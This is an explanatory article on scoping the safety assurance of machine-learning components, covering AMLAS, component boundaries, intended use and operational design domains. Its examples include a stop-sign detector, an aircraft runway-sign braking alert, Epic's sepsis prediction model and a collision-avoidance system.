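# Scoping the Safety Assurance of a Machine-Learning Component

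## What does it mean to scope the safety assurance of a machine-learning component?

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. For a machine-learning (ML) component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data, this starts with scoping. Engineers write down what the component is, which system it serves, where that system will operate, and what the component must do to keep the system safe. They need this scope before they can argue about whether the component meets those requirements.

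*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that uses a neural network to find stop signs. A camera films the road, and software cleans up and resizes each frame. The network then draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A database keeps track of the objects, and a decision component uses it to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

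Suppose the supplier reports that the detector is 95% accurate. If the supplier counted signs, the car misses one in twenty, and a passenger who meets four stop signs a day will ride through one every five days on average. If the supplier counted video frames, the danger depends on how the misses are distributed. Scattered misses do little harm because each sign stays in view for many frames, and the decision component gets another chance a fraction of a second later. But if the misses all fall on one sign half hidden by a hedge, the car runs that sign every time.

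The figure also leaves out the consequences of a miss. On a deserted road there may be none, but at a busy junction the car enters crossing traffic at speed. How early the detector must find the sign depends on the car's speed and how well it brakes in the wet. A count of correct labels would also record some errors as successes. On a motorway, the detector may recognise a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next junction but put it in the wrong place. If the car then stops on the main carriageway, it may cause a crash. Paterson and colleagues do eventually use 95% in a requirement, but they tie it to frames, a distance and the car's planned path.

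### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the accident that may follow. A car too close to a junction to stop in time is in a hazardous state, and the collision is the accident. The missed sign is a failure of one part, not a hazard or an accident, and whether it becomes dangerous depends on what the rest of the car and the traffic do next.

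Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In civil aviation, the worse the effects of a failure condition, the lower the probability regulators accept. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a "minor" failure condition, meaning a hazard whose effects go no further than, say, some discomfort for passengers or slightly more work for the crew. Regulators accept a probability of up to one in a thousand per flight hour for it.

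A system safety requirement states what the whole system must or must not do to keep such a risk acceptable. For example, the car must stop at stop signs. No single part can do that alone, so engineers divide the requirement among the camera, the detector, the decision component and the brakes. This division is called allocation, and the detector's share is its allocated safety requirement.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control.

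The machine-learning model is a mathematical function, f, that turns inputs (here, images) into outputs (boxes and labels). The component includes the model, the hardware and software that run it, and any processing before or after it that the engineers place inside the boundary.

Supervised learning is the usual way to produce such a model. People collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a street scene with every sign marked. The right answers come from some true function, g, that nobody can write down. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside f to reduce the "loss", a measure of how far f's answers are from the marked ones. Developers hope that f will also generalise, meaning that it will give right answers for inputs outside the training set. A single high-definition frame holds over six million values, so even a very large training set covers only a tiny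 fraction of the images the camera could produce.

### Why the usual assurance of software does not carry over

In conventional software assurance, engineers start with requirements on the aircraft or car, derive requirements on each system and then on each item in it, write code to meet them, and check every level against the one above. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains where this process fails for machine learning in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. A designer cannot derive detailed requirements for a learned implementation, because the lowest-level description of its behaviour is the trained network itself. That network may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and no engineer can trace them to a requirement about runways or signs.

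Testing runs into the same difficulty. As *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out, a learned component has no complete specification, and for most inputs nobody has recorded the expected output. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Engineers train a network to recognize stop signs largely because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show one. The training data takes the place of the missing specification, and tests of the code don't check that data.

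Checks on code can miss faults in data, even in ordinary software. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls how the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 by sending out a flawed configuration file. The company had validated its last code release months earlier, and the July update contained only data.

Aviation has a further difficulty, which Pai sets out. Its guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They treat errors as mistakes in development and demand more rigorous development as the consequences of failure get worse. That suits code, where a wrong answer usually traces back to a mistake that someone can find and fix. A trained network can run exactly as its developers built it and still be wrong on some inputs, simply because it generalises imperfectly. Pai therefore expects regulators to ask for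 numerical safety targets for ML components on top of rigorous development, and he defines a failure probability for a model. In simplified notation it is

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(x) is how often x turns up in use.

Training determines w. Once the model stops learning, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors repeat. But p depends on where the model is used. A detector that errs only in fog has a tiny failure probability in a desert town and a large one on a misty coast, even though its weights are the same. The formula also counts every wrong answer alike, whether it leads to a needless tap on the brakes or to a collision, so even a careful reliability figure leaves out the severity of the harm.

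Medicine has a real example of p shifting. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a study of software that classifies skin lesions. The software was more accurate than clinicians on images like those in its training data, but did significantly worse on images from elsewhere.

### Safety belongs to a system in its context

Accuracy, reliability and safety are different claims. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how ML components fail in different situations, reserves "performance" for scores on a task, such as recall (the share of real signs that a sign detector finds). It reserves "reliability" for a probability about the component's behaviour. Safety concerns what happens to people when the component runs inside a particular system.

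*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather models used in aviation are often wrong, but flying stays safe because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still be unsafe when people use it to persecute a minority.

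The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of carrying a safety claim from one context to another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. The subsystem did not use machine learning, but someone who moves a trained detector from a lorry to a car could just as easily make the same mistake.

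Context also determines how much assurance is enough. Shaw argues that the confidence engineers need should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, since a person who is watching may notice a problem and step in. The same stop-sign detection network would need very different evidence if it controlled the brakes alone than if it prompted an attentive driver.

Even if safety exists only at the level of the system, a safety case for a component can, in practice, make a conditional claim. It can claim that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a specific system and environment. Scoping defines the conditions on which this claim depends.

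### AMLAS

The best-developed method for making that kind of claim is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Six researchers at the University of York wrote it: Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. They published it in February 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and the same six produced the 2025 journal version, which contains the stop-sign case. AMLAS has six stages:

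1. Scoping describes the component, its system and its environment, and allocates safety requirements to the component.
2. Requirements assurance translates those into requirements that engineers can measure on a model, and justifies the translation.
3. Data management specifies, gathers and checks the data for training, testing and verification.
4. Model learning produces candidate models, records the choices behind them and selects one that passes the developers' own tests.
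5. Model verification, independent of development, checks the selected model on data that played no part in building it.
6. Model deployment puts the model into the real system, tests it there and plans how to monitor it in use.

The assurance work runs alongside development, and its results can send the team back to earlier steps. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the team may need to collect more foggy images, change the model or reconsider the requirements.

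AMLAS focuses primarily on offline supervised learning, where training ends before the model goes into service. The FAA calls the result "learned AI" and treats "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation, as a research topic. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models. The scoping stage seems less tied to offline supervised learning than the other stages are, since *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error and leaves scoping unchanged.

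### What goes into scoping and what comes out

Scoping needs four inputs. One is the set of system safety requirements, which come from a hazard analysis of the whole system. That analysis must show how a wrong output from the component could contribute to a hazard, and should specify how much risk is acceptable. Another is a description of the environment in which the system is used, where the relevant conditions can be social as well as physical. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. The predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds.

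The system description shows how the component connects to sensors, actuators and the rest of the system. It affects how safety requirements are allocated, because a backup that does not rely on machine learning may reduce the component's share. A human supervisor may also reduce it, provided the engineers allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The last description covers the component's own role, inputs and outputs. For a cancer-screening component, this includes the types of X-ray machine that may supply its images.

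From these the team produces the allocated safety requirements and a written argument, based on a template, that connects them to the rest of the safety case. The requirements contain no ML terms. In one example from the guidance, a car is 50 metres from a crossing, and the object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. A radar or a human lookout could in principle satisfy that requirement. The second stage narrows the subject from the component to the model inside it, and restates the requirement as something a developer can measure. The boxes drawn around pedestrians may be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

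AMLAS explicitly assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system got the allocated requirements right, and it leaves the proof to the system's safety case. If the assumption is false, the later stages can produce excellent evidence that the component meets the wrong requirement.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development time and for not fully working out how its arguments fit into system-level safety cases. The first criticism applies less to the journal version, which gives in-service monitoring a large role. The second still holds, and Paterson and colleagues largely concede it when they say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system.

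That wider view is often missing in practice. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from York's programme on autonomous systems, not all of them applications of AMLAS, and found that only one, on ambulance calls, had used a method for understanding the wider work setting. Teams that have tried to scope carefully have found it hard. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge for a system that recommends sepsis treatment, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what unsafe treatment would look like.

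The results can also need revising after the system enters use. One team used AMLAS as the basis for assuring a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Deployment revealed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had not identified, so the team returned to the hazard analysis. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map, and a test of classification accuracy would have counted that as correct.

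## Where does the component begin and end?

The prostate-cancer software could give the right diagnosis but draw the wrong map. Analysts are more likely to look for this failure if the component description lists the map as an output. Hawkins and colleagues want the description to cover both the component's role and its interfaces with the rest of the system.

For a cancer-screening component, the list of permitted X-ray machines must include their settings, because performance can vary with both. The description also records that the output is a diagnosis and that a clinician receives it. If a booking system received the result instead and cancelled follow-up visits after every negative, the model would be the same, but a missed tumour would be far more dangerous because no clinician would look at the case.

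The component's inputs need to be described in two ways. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Richard Hawkins (2025), the lead author of AMLAS, applies the car industry's AI specification to the stop-sign detector. He separates the "semantic" input space, the road scenes in which the car must drive safely, from the "syntactic" one, which covers matters such as the format, size and resolution of the images. A new camera may make the syntactic description out of date, even though the roads stay the same.

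The description also has to specify the computing platform, which is part of the component, as well as how often the component produces an output and how late an output can be before it is useless.

### Model, component, subsystem and system

Vision-based landing shows how a component differs from the model inside it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes a three-stage component that works out an aircraft's position and orientation relative to a runway. A neural network finds the runway in the camera image and outputs a box around it, and the last stage calculates the aircraft's position without machine learning. An error in that position may come from the network or from the calculation.

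EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, named these levels in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. An AI-based system consists of subsystems, at least one of which contains an "AI/ML constituent", the agency's term for a component. The constituent is a bounded group of hardware and software items that support one function of the subsystem. At least one item contains a model, and the others do the conventional processing the model needs before and after it runs.

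ED-324, an aviation standard for developing products that use machine learning, has a very similar definition. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a draft in which requirements pass from the system to the constituent, then to a description of the model, and finally to the hardware and software that run it. Engineers who skip the requirements on the constituent may have to return to them later. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) notes that earlier work had followed only the EASA paper and had not detailed these requirements. The engineers needed them once they had to verify the implementation.

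For cars, the main reference is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024). Its central unit is the "AI system", defined as an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models" (quoted in Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits with ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Each part of an AI system is an "AI component", which can be a model or a pre- or post-processing step. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the models and the AI system as a whole, so a conventional filter inside the system stays under ISO 26262.

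| Term | What it contains | Conventional pre- and post-processing |
|---|---|---|
| ML component (AMLAS) | A model and the hardware and software that run it | Left open by the definition |
| AI/ML constituent (EU aviation) | One or more models and the items grouped with them for one subsystem function | Inside, if the model needs it |
| AI system (ISO/PAS 8800) | One or more models and any processing components around them | Can be inside, but under ISO 26262 |

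The terms are easy to confuse. A filter with no machine learning can be an "AI component" in a car, but nobody using AMLAS would call it an ML component. The units also differ in size. The European constituent supports one function of one subsystem, but an "item" in the car standards is a function of the whole vehicle, so an AI system could be very large.

Some rules depend on where the boundary lies. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only constituents that contain no items at the two most demanding levels of development rigour. EASA doesn't limit this restriction to items that contain a model. Under a literal reading, a conventional filter at one of those levels would rule out an application if the engineers placed the filter inside the constituent, but not if they placed it outside.

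ISO/PAS 8800 also defines what counts as an AI model. The model must produce its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues find this helpful because it excludes software that only follows predefined rules, whereas they think the EU AI Act's definition could include any sufficiently complex set of rules.

These vocabularies are still changing. ISO plans a series of standards numbered 8800. The first part, *Road Vehicles*, covers definitions and concepts and entered preparation on 7 October 2026. EASA has released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which covers more kinds of AI.

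### A braking system that reads runway signs

Aircraft on the ground must keep out of some areas, such as a taxiway that is one-way in the other direction or a road that crosses their path. "No Entry" signs mark these areas. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, analysed a system that looks for the signs with a neural network. A year later Pai redrew its architecture, with six flows of data:

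1. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft sends video to the pre-processing software.
2. The pre-processing sends the sign detector a sequence of images of the same kind as those in its training data.
3. The detector, a deep neural network running on its own hardware, reports for each image whether it has found a sign.
4. A confirmation step counts the detections in a set of 12 images, in any order. If there are enough, it reports a confirmed sign to the braking controller.
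5. The controller sends an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew.
6. The controller can also send a signal to the aircraft's brakes.

Pai studies the alert but not automatic braking. The crew are still expected to see the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted.

The number of images depends on the aircraft and its pilots as well as the network. Pai reuses the original figures: a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who needs three seconds to react, braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. By a rough calculation, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to detect the sign and confirm it. To fit 12 images into that time, the detector must deliver about ten results a second.

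Suppose a cheaper processor runs the same network at five results a second. Filling the set of 12 results takes 2.4 seconds, and if confirmation comes only at the end, the aircraft stops about 18 metres past the sign. The network has made no more mistakes than before. A reader could not foresee this overrun from a component description that left out the platform and the timing.

### The dispute over the confirmation step

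According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the sign detector alone as the machine-learning component. Their architecture has no pre-processing, and they place the confirmation step, which they call tracking, in the braking controller. Pai includes the pre-processing, the detector and the confirmation step in the component. He argues that confirmation is too closely tied to sign detection to be sensibly separated from it.

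Under the 2024 boundary, the component is responsible for what it reports about each image, whereas under Pai's it is responsible for whether it confirms a sign that is really there. The difference matters when the misses are concentrated on particular signs, such as the stop sign half hidden by a hedge.

Suppose an aircraft passes 100 signs and the detector processes 12 images of each. It misses the sign in 84 of the 1,200 images, or 7%. The confirmation step requires six detections of a sign, the number Pai chooses, before the crew receive an alert. If the detector never misses the same sign more than once, all 100 signs are confirmed. But if the misses come in runs of seven, each on a single sign, 12 signs get only five detections each and the crew receive no alert for them.

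The detector's score per image is the same in both cases, and the controller has applied its rule correctly. Each team could therefore show that its own part had worked if the boundary were narrow, but with Pai's boundary the component has failed on 12 signs, and its builders have to find out why.

Dmitriev and colleagues count missed signs as a tracking failure by the controller, caused by the detector. Pai separates errors in the controller's logic from errors in its input, and assigns the input errors to the component. He keeps the original failure budgets and mainly changes which part has to meet them.

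Pai's boundary seems better for this aircraft because the confirmation step uses only the detector's results. In Hawkins's self-driving car example, by contrast, a database of objects combines the detections with data from other channels, and Hawkins leaves both the database and the decision component outside the AI system. Confirmation would fit better in the aircraft's braking controller if the controller checked each sign against an airport map before confirming it, because a wrong map could then cause a missed alert that the detector's developers could do nothing about.

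### Boundaries that are too tight or too wide

It is easy to draw the boundary too tightly and leave out pre-processing. In the braking system, pre-processing keeps the images in service consistent with those used in training. Suppose the camera team owns that software and changes how it brightens dark scenes. The camera team is satisfied because the pictures look clearer. The detector's developers test on stored images, so their results stay the same. Neither team has tested the detector on the new images, so a problem may first appear in service, at night on a taxiway.

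A boundary that is too wide creates a different problem. If the component included the controller, the crew and the brakes, its requirement might be that the aircraft never enters a prohibited area. Meeting that requirement would depend on how fast the pilot reacted and how well the tyres gripped, which no set of labelled images could test. The work of the model's developers alone would not determine whether the requirement was met.

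If nobody has divided up the vehicle's requirements, the developer of an AI component may receive only the target for the whole vehicle, which in effect makes the whole vehicle the component. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the vehicle as a whole. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the specification for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets and assigned them to the AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can hand control back to the driver.

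A good place to end the component is an output that its developers can check against a known right answer and that the system's engineers can connect to a hazard. A confirmed sign and the position of a landing aircraft both meet these conditions. The box that the network draws around the runway meets only the first until someone works out how an error in the box affects the position.

Even with a sensible boundary, the component may have to do more than it can. Skoglund and colleagues list some system-level ways to reduce the demands on it, such as narrowing the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor. Each one alters the component's surroundings, so the team then has to revise the description.

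### Monitors and fallbacks

Skoglund and colleagues also examine an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, overheating and, in extreme cases, a runaway reaction in the battery. To prevent this, a simpler monitor without AI checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate.

A monitor is attractive because engineers can assign it the strictest safety requirements, and it is much easier to verify than the AI component. But it fully relieves the AI component of those requirements only if it can step in whenever the component fails, which it can't do here. The estimator must still handle some faults itself, including readings that freeze at a plausible value or are off by a constant amount. Estimates that are too low are a particular concern because they are linked to the most severe hazard, battery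 gas escaping into the passenger compartment. A component description that said only "protected by a monitor" would omit what the estimator must still handle.

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) treats the monitor as a separate component, which raises an alert when, for example, the incoming data has drifted. This makes sense because a monitor that shares the machine-learning component's hardware and inputs may fail along with it. The separation also adds an interface, since the machine-learning component has to supply the information the monitor needs. If the monitor itself uses machine learning, it needs its own boundary and requirements. ISO explicitly includes AI used as a safety mechanism in the scope of its specification.

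Some checks have to involve both sides of the boundary. In Hawkins's example car, pre-processing inside the AI system can reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, or one that shows damage to the camera. The rest of the car can then switch to a safe state. The rejection is therefore an output, and the description should specify which part of the car receives it. Otherwise the detector may send nothing, and the decision component may treat the missing output as an empty road.

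People acting as a fallback are outside the component, but its description still depends on them. During the three seconds allowed for the pilot, the vehicle covers more than half of the 85 metres available to the braking system. If the controller sent its signal straight to the brakes, the system would gain those three seconds, but the pilot could no longer ignore a false alarm.

### Components from a supplier

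A company that sells sign detectors may not know which camera a customer will use, how fast the vehicle will travel or what will happen to the output. It can still promise that the component will perform to a stated level if its inputs meet stated assumptions. Pai describes research on pedestrian detection that formalizes this kind of promise as an "assume-guarantee contract".

Pai's assumptions about the braking system show what such a contract would need to contain. He assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and is firmly mounted, that images arrive undamaged and in the right order, and that pre-processing adds nothing harmful to them. He also assumes that the scene contains no other object that the detector could mistake for a "No Entry" sign. A buyer can inspect a camera mounting, but the assumption about the scene depends on every airport the aircraft visits, and many buyers would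 find it false. The assumption about pre-processing is also awkward, because Pai places that software inside the component but his analysis does not yet cover its failures. He plans to relax this assumption in later work.

The supplier also has to pass information back. Hawkins explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the engineers of the surrounding system if the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. A meeting may be enough if both teams work for the same company, but an outside supplier may be reluctant to list its product's weaknesses in writing, so the buyer should ask for that list in the contract.

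A buyer is in the weakest position when it cannot examine the model at all. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on large language models in cars, distinguishes the "upstream" assurance that only the model's provider can give from the "downstream" assurance left to those who install it. The installers may carry legal duties for a model whose internal workings they can't see. They can at least measure some things themselves, such as how long the model takes to answer on the car's hardware.

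The buyer of a ready-made model still has to write requirements for it. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* holds that a component has requirements derived from its system even when engineers start with an existing model and build the system around it. If the component fails tests against those requirements, the buyer can look for another supplier or redesign the system so that the component's requirements are less demanding.

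## What is the component for, and under what conditions will it be used?

A company that buys a ready-made sign detector can't test it properly until it knows who will rely on the output, and where. A statement of intended use describes the detector's task and who will rely on its output. An operational design domain (ODD) explicitly describes the circumstances in which a system or component should work.

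### Intended use

For the aircraft braking system that Pai analysed, the statement might read as follows. The component confirms "No Entry" signs beside a taxiway. The flight crew use it, but a mistake also affects the passengers and anyone driving across the aircraft's path. The crew use the alert to decide whether to brake, but must still look for the signs themselves. The component is not to be used for automatic braking.

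The statement also needs to cover foreseeable misuse, which is often innocent. After months without an alert, a crew may begin to assume that silence means the way is clear, and read a checklist while taxiing. A warning in the manual is unlikely to prevent this, so the designers have to either keep the crew watching the taxiway or set the component's requirements for a less attentive crew.

EASA expects applicants to list every kind of end user, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed training. Applicants then state each user's goals and tasks with the system, at the highest level at which person and machine interact. For the braking system, a task at this level would be taxiing to the runway without entering a prohibited area, rather than finding a sign in an image. A "concept of operations" puts these tasks into scenarios and divides them between people and machine. Some of the scenarios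 must cover the system not performing as expected.

EASA also grades systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the person decides and acts, as with the runway alert. At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with remote monitoring at most. Connecting the alert to the brakes would move the system up at least one level, even without retraining the network.

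Designers can enforce some exclusions. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, gives the example of Waymo, a self-driving taxi company whose passengers cannot choose a destination outside the approved area. An exclusion that appears only in a manual depends on people reading and obeying it, even where the manual's statement of use has formal legal status as the product's "intended purpose".

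### When a person checks the output

Human oversight can reduce what the component has to achieve. HORIBA MIRA compares driver aids, such as automatic emergency braking, with cars that drive themselves. A driver aid sometimes fails to brake or brakes unnecessarily, and HORIBA MIRA accepts this because an attentive driver remains responsible. When nobody has to watch the road, the same failures become a major concern, and the manufacturer has to search much harder for the rare situations that cause them.

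This allowance is justified only if the person can catch the error. They need their own view of the situation, enough time to act, and the skill and authority to overrule the machine. A pilot on a taxiway can see through the windscreen and has about three seconds to act. A clinician who receives a diagnosis without the X-ray has nothing to check it against. This is one reason Hawkins and colleagues want the developers of a cancer-screening component to record how closely an independent clinician scrutinises its output.

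Automation bias can remove much of the benefit. Hawkins and colleagues offer no way of calculating its effect, but a rough model gives an idea of the size:

missed = m × [a + (1 − a) × h]

Here m is the share of tumours that the component misses, h is the share of those that a clinician would also miss after a proper look, and a is the share of negative results that the clinician accepts without a proper look. If m and h are both 10% and the clinician always looks properly, the two together miss 10 tumours in every 1,000. If the clinician accepts half of the negative results without a proper look, they miss 55, even though the component still misses only 10% of tumours.

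Even the lower figure may be optimistic, because a tumour too faint for the software to detect may also be hard for a person to see. Engineers who want to count human oversight as a safeguard should therefore measure how well people perform with the component, not without it.

### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

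In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

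Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. In 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would raise alerts for about 180 patients. Only about 23 of them would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 47 cases. Clinicians who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, which is the opposite of automation bias but just as damaging to any plan that relies on a person's response.

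Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what the model was supposed to predict. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care, whereas the researchers used criteria from US public health bodies. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

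The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. A statement of intended use that specified the event to predict and how early the warning had to arrive might have exposed both problems before hospitals installed the model.

The model's performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests.

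Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trains on local data and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it in live use through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It beat the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

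However, these figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and had no complete blood count. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour when no count is available, as the scores vary too much. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at the University of Michigan.

The researchers then compared the sites, using the alert threshold at each site that caught 60% of the remaining cases. At Michigan, about 30 of every 100 sepsis patients had no usable score before they fell ill, and the model caught about 42 of the other 70. At Emory, it caught about 54 of every 100. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught even fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

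The second version is an improvement, but staff would still have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. It may also have overestimated the model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the first.

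### What an ODD contains

How quickly a hospital's laboratory returns a blood count determines which patients the model can help, even though it is independent of the model's code. Such conditions belong in the operational design domain (ODD).

An operational design domain (ODD) lists attributes of the surroundings and gives each one a range or a set of allowed values. The car industry usually sorts these attributes into three groups: scenery (fixed things such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (things that move, such as cyclists). An ODD can also cover the state of sensors and equipment, for example whether a component has to keep working when a camera is dirty or has failed.

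Specialists disagree about whether an operational design domain (ODD) should include information about the vehicle itself. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification for ODDs, includes the vehicle among the dynamic elements. HORIBA MIRA objects that an ODD should describe what the vehicle encounters, not the vehicle. It recommends a separate "minimum equipment list", an idea from aviation, which lists what must be working in each mode. A car that loses a sensor might then continue at a lower speed, or only in good weather.

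An exclusion means that the system must not operate in the stated condition, so someone or something has to recognise the condition in time. This is feasible for snow, because a car can detect it and stop safely, but not for an electric scooter that appears from behind a van. Even if the manufacturer excludes scooters from the ODD, the car still has to avoid hitting the rider, and HORIBA MIRA concludes that the test programme must cover such encounters in full.

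Ranges can also depend on each other. HORIBA MIRA quotes guidance that allows a trial vehicle to travel at 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain. A plain list that includes both rain and 70 mph would permit driving at 70 mph in rain.

### From the system's domain to the component's

In the car industry, "operational design domain" (ODD) usually means the conditions for the whole vehicle. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD), and keeps "ODD" for the more detailed description of conditions for the machine-learning constituent. EASA requires both because a description adequate for pilots and aircraft designers is too coarse for choosing data. Developers use the ODD to guide how they select, collect and prepare the training data, and later compare the data in service against it.

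Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, worked through this process in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Their example is pyCASX, an experimental system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Existing systems of this type look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware. pyCASX compresses these tables with neural networks. One component gives vertical advice, such as to climb, and another gives horizontal advice. They learn from different data, so each needs its own ODD.

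The team went through the conditions for the whole system and asked which of them mattered to each component. They then converted those conditions into terms that the component can perceive, added the properties of the sensors, and drew a diagram of an encounter between two aircraft to look for anything they had missed. For the vertical component, the main changes were these:

| Condition in the system's OD | Entry in the vertical component's ODD |
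|---|---|
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Difference in altitude between the aircraft, up to 10,000 feet either way |
| Any latitude and longitude | None |
| Instrument or visual flight rules | Kept, because the rules affect how aircraft behave |
| Horizontal speed up to 600 knots | None (used by the horizontal component) |
| Vertical speed up to 5,000 feet per minute either way | Kept |
| Position from GPS | GPS error: none |
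| A pilot on board or a remote pilot | Pilot reaction time: 0 seconds |

The altitude entry shows why the second description is needed. Someone who read only the OD might collect encounters at every altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 feet but have very few with the aircraft 8,000 feet apart. The new limit follows from the aircraft's vertical rates and how far ahead the component looks, which is up to 60 seconds. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, the gap between them changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds.

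The last two entries, zero GPS error and zero reaction time, are less convincing. Werner and colleagues set the GPS error to zero because large errors are rare at high altitude, and they took the reaction time from earlier research. But in their concept of operations, the pilot first judges whether the advice is safe to follow, and at the maximum closing rate a three-second delay would reduce separation by 500 feet. Read literally, the two entries exclude every real flight from the ODD. They do at least let a reviewer see and challenge the assumptions.

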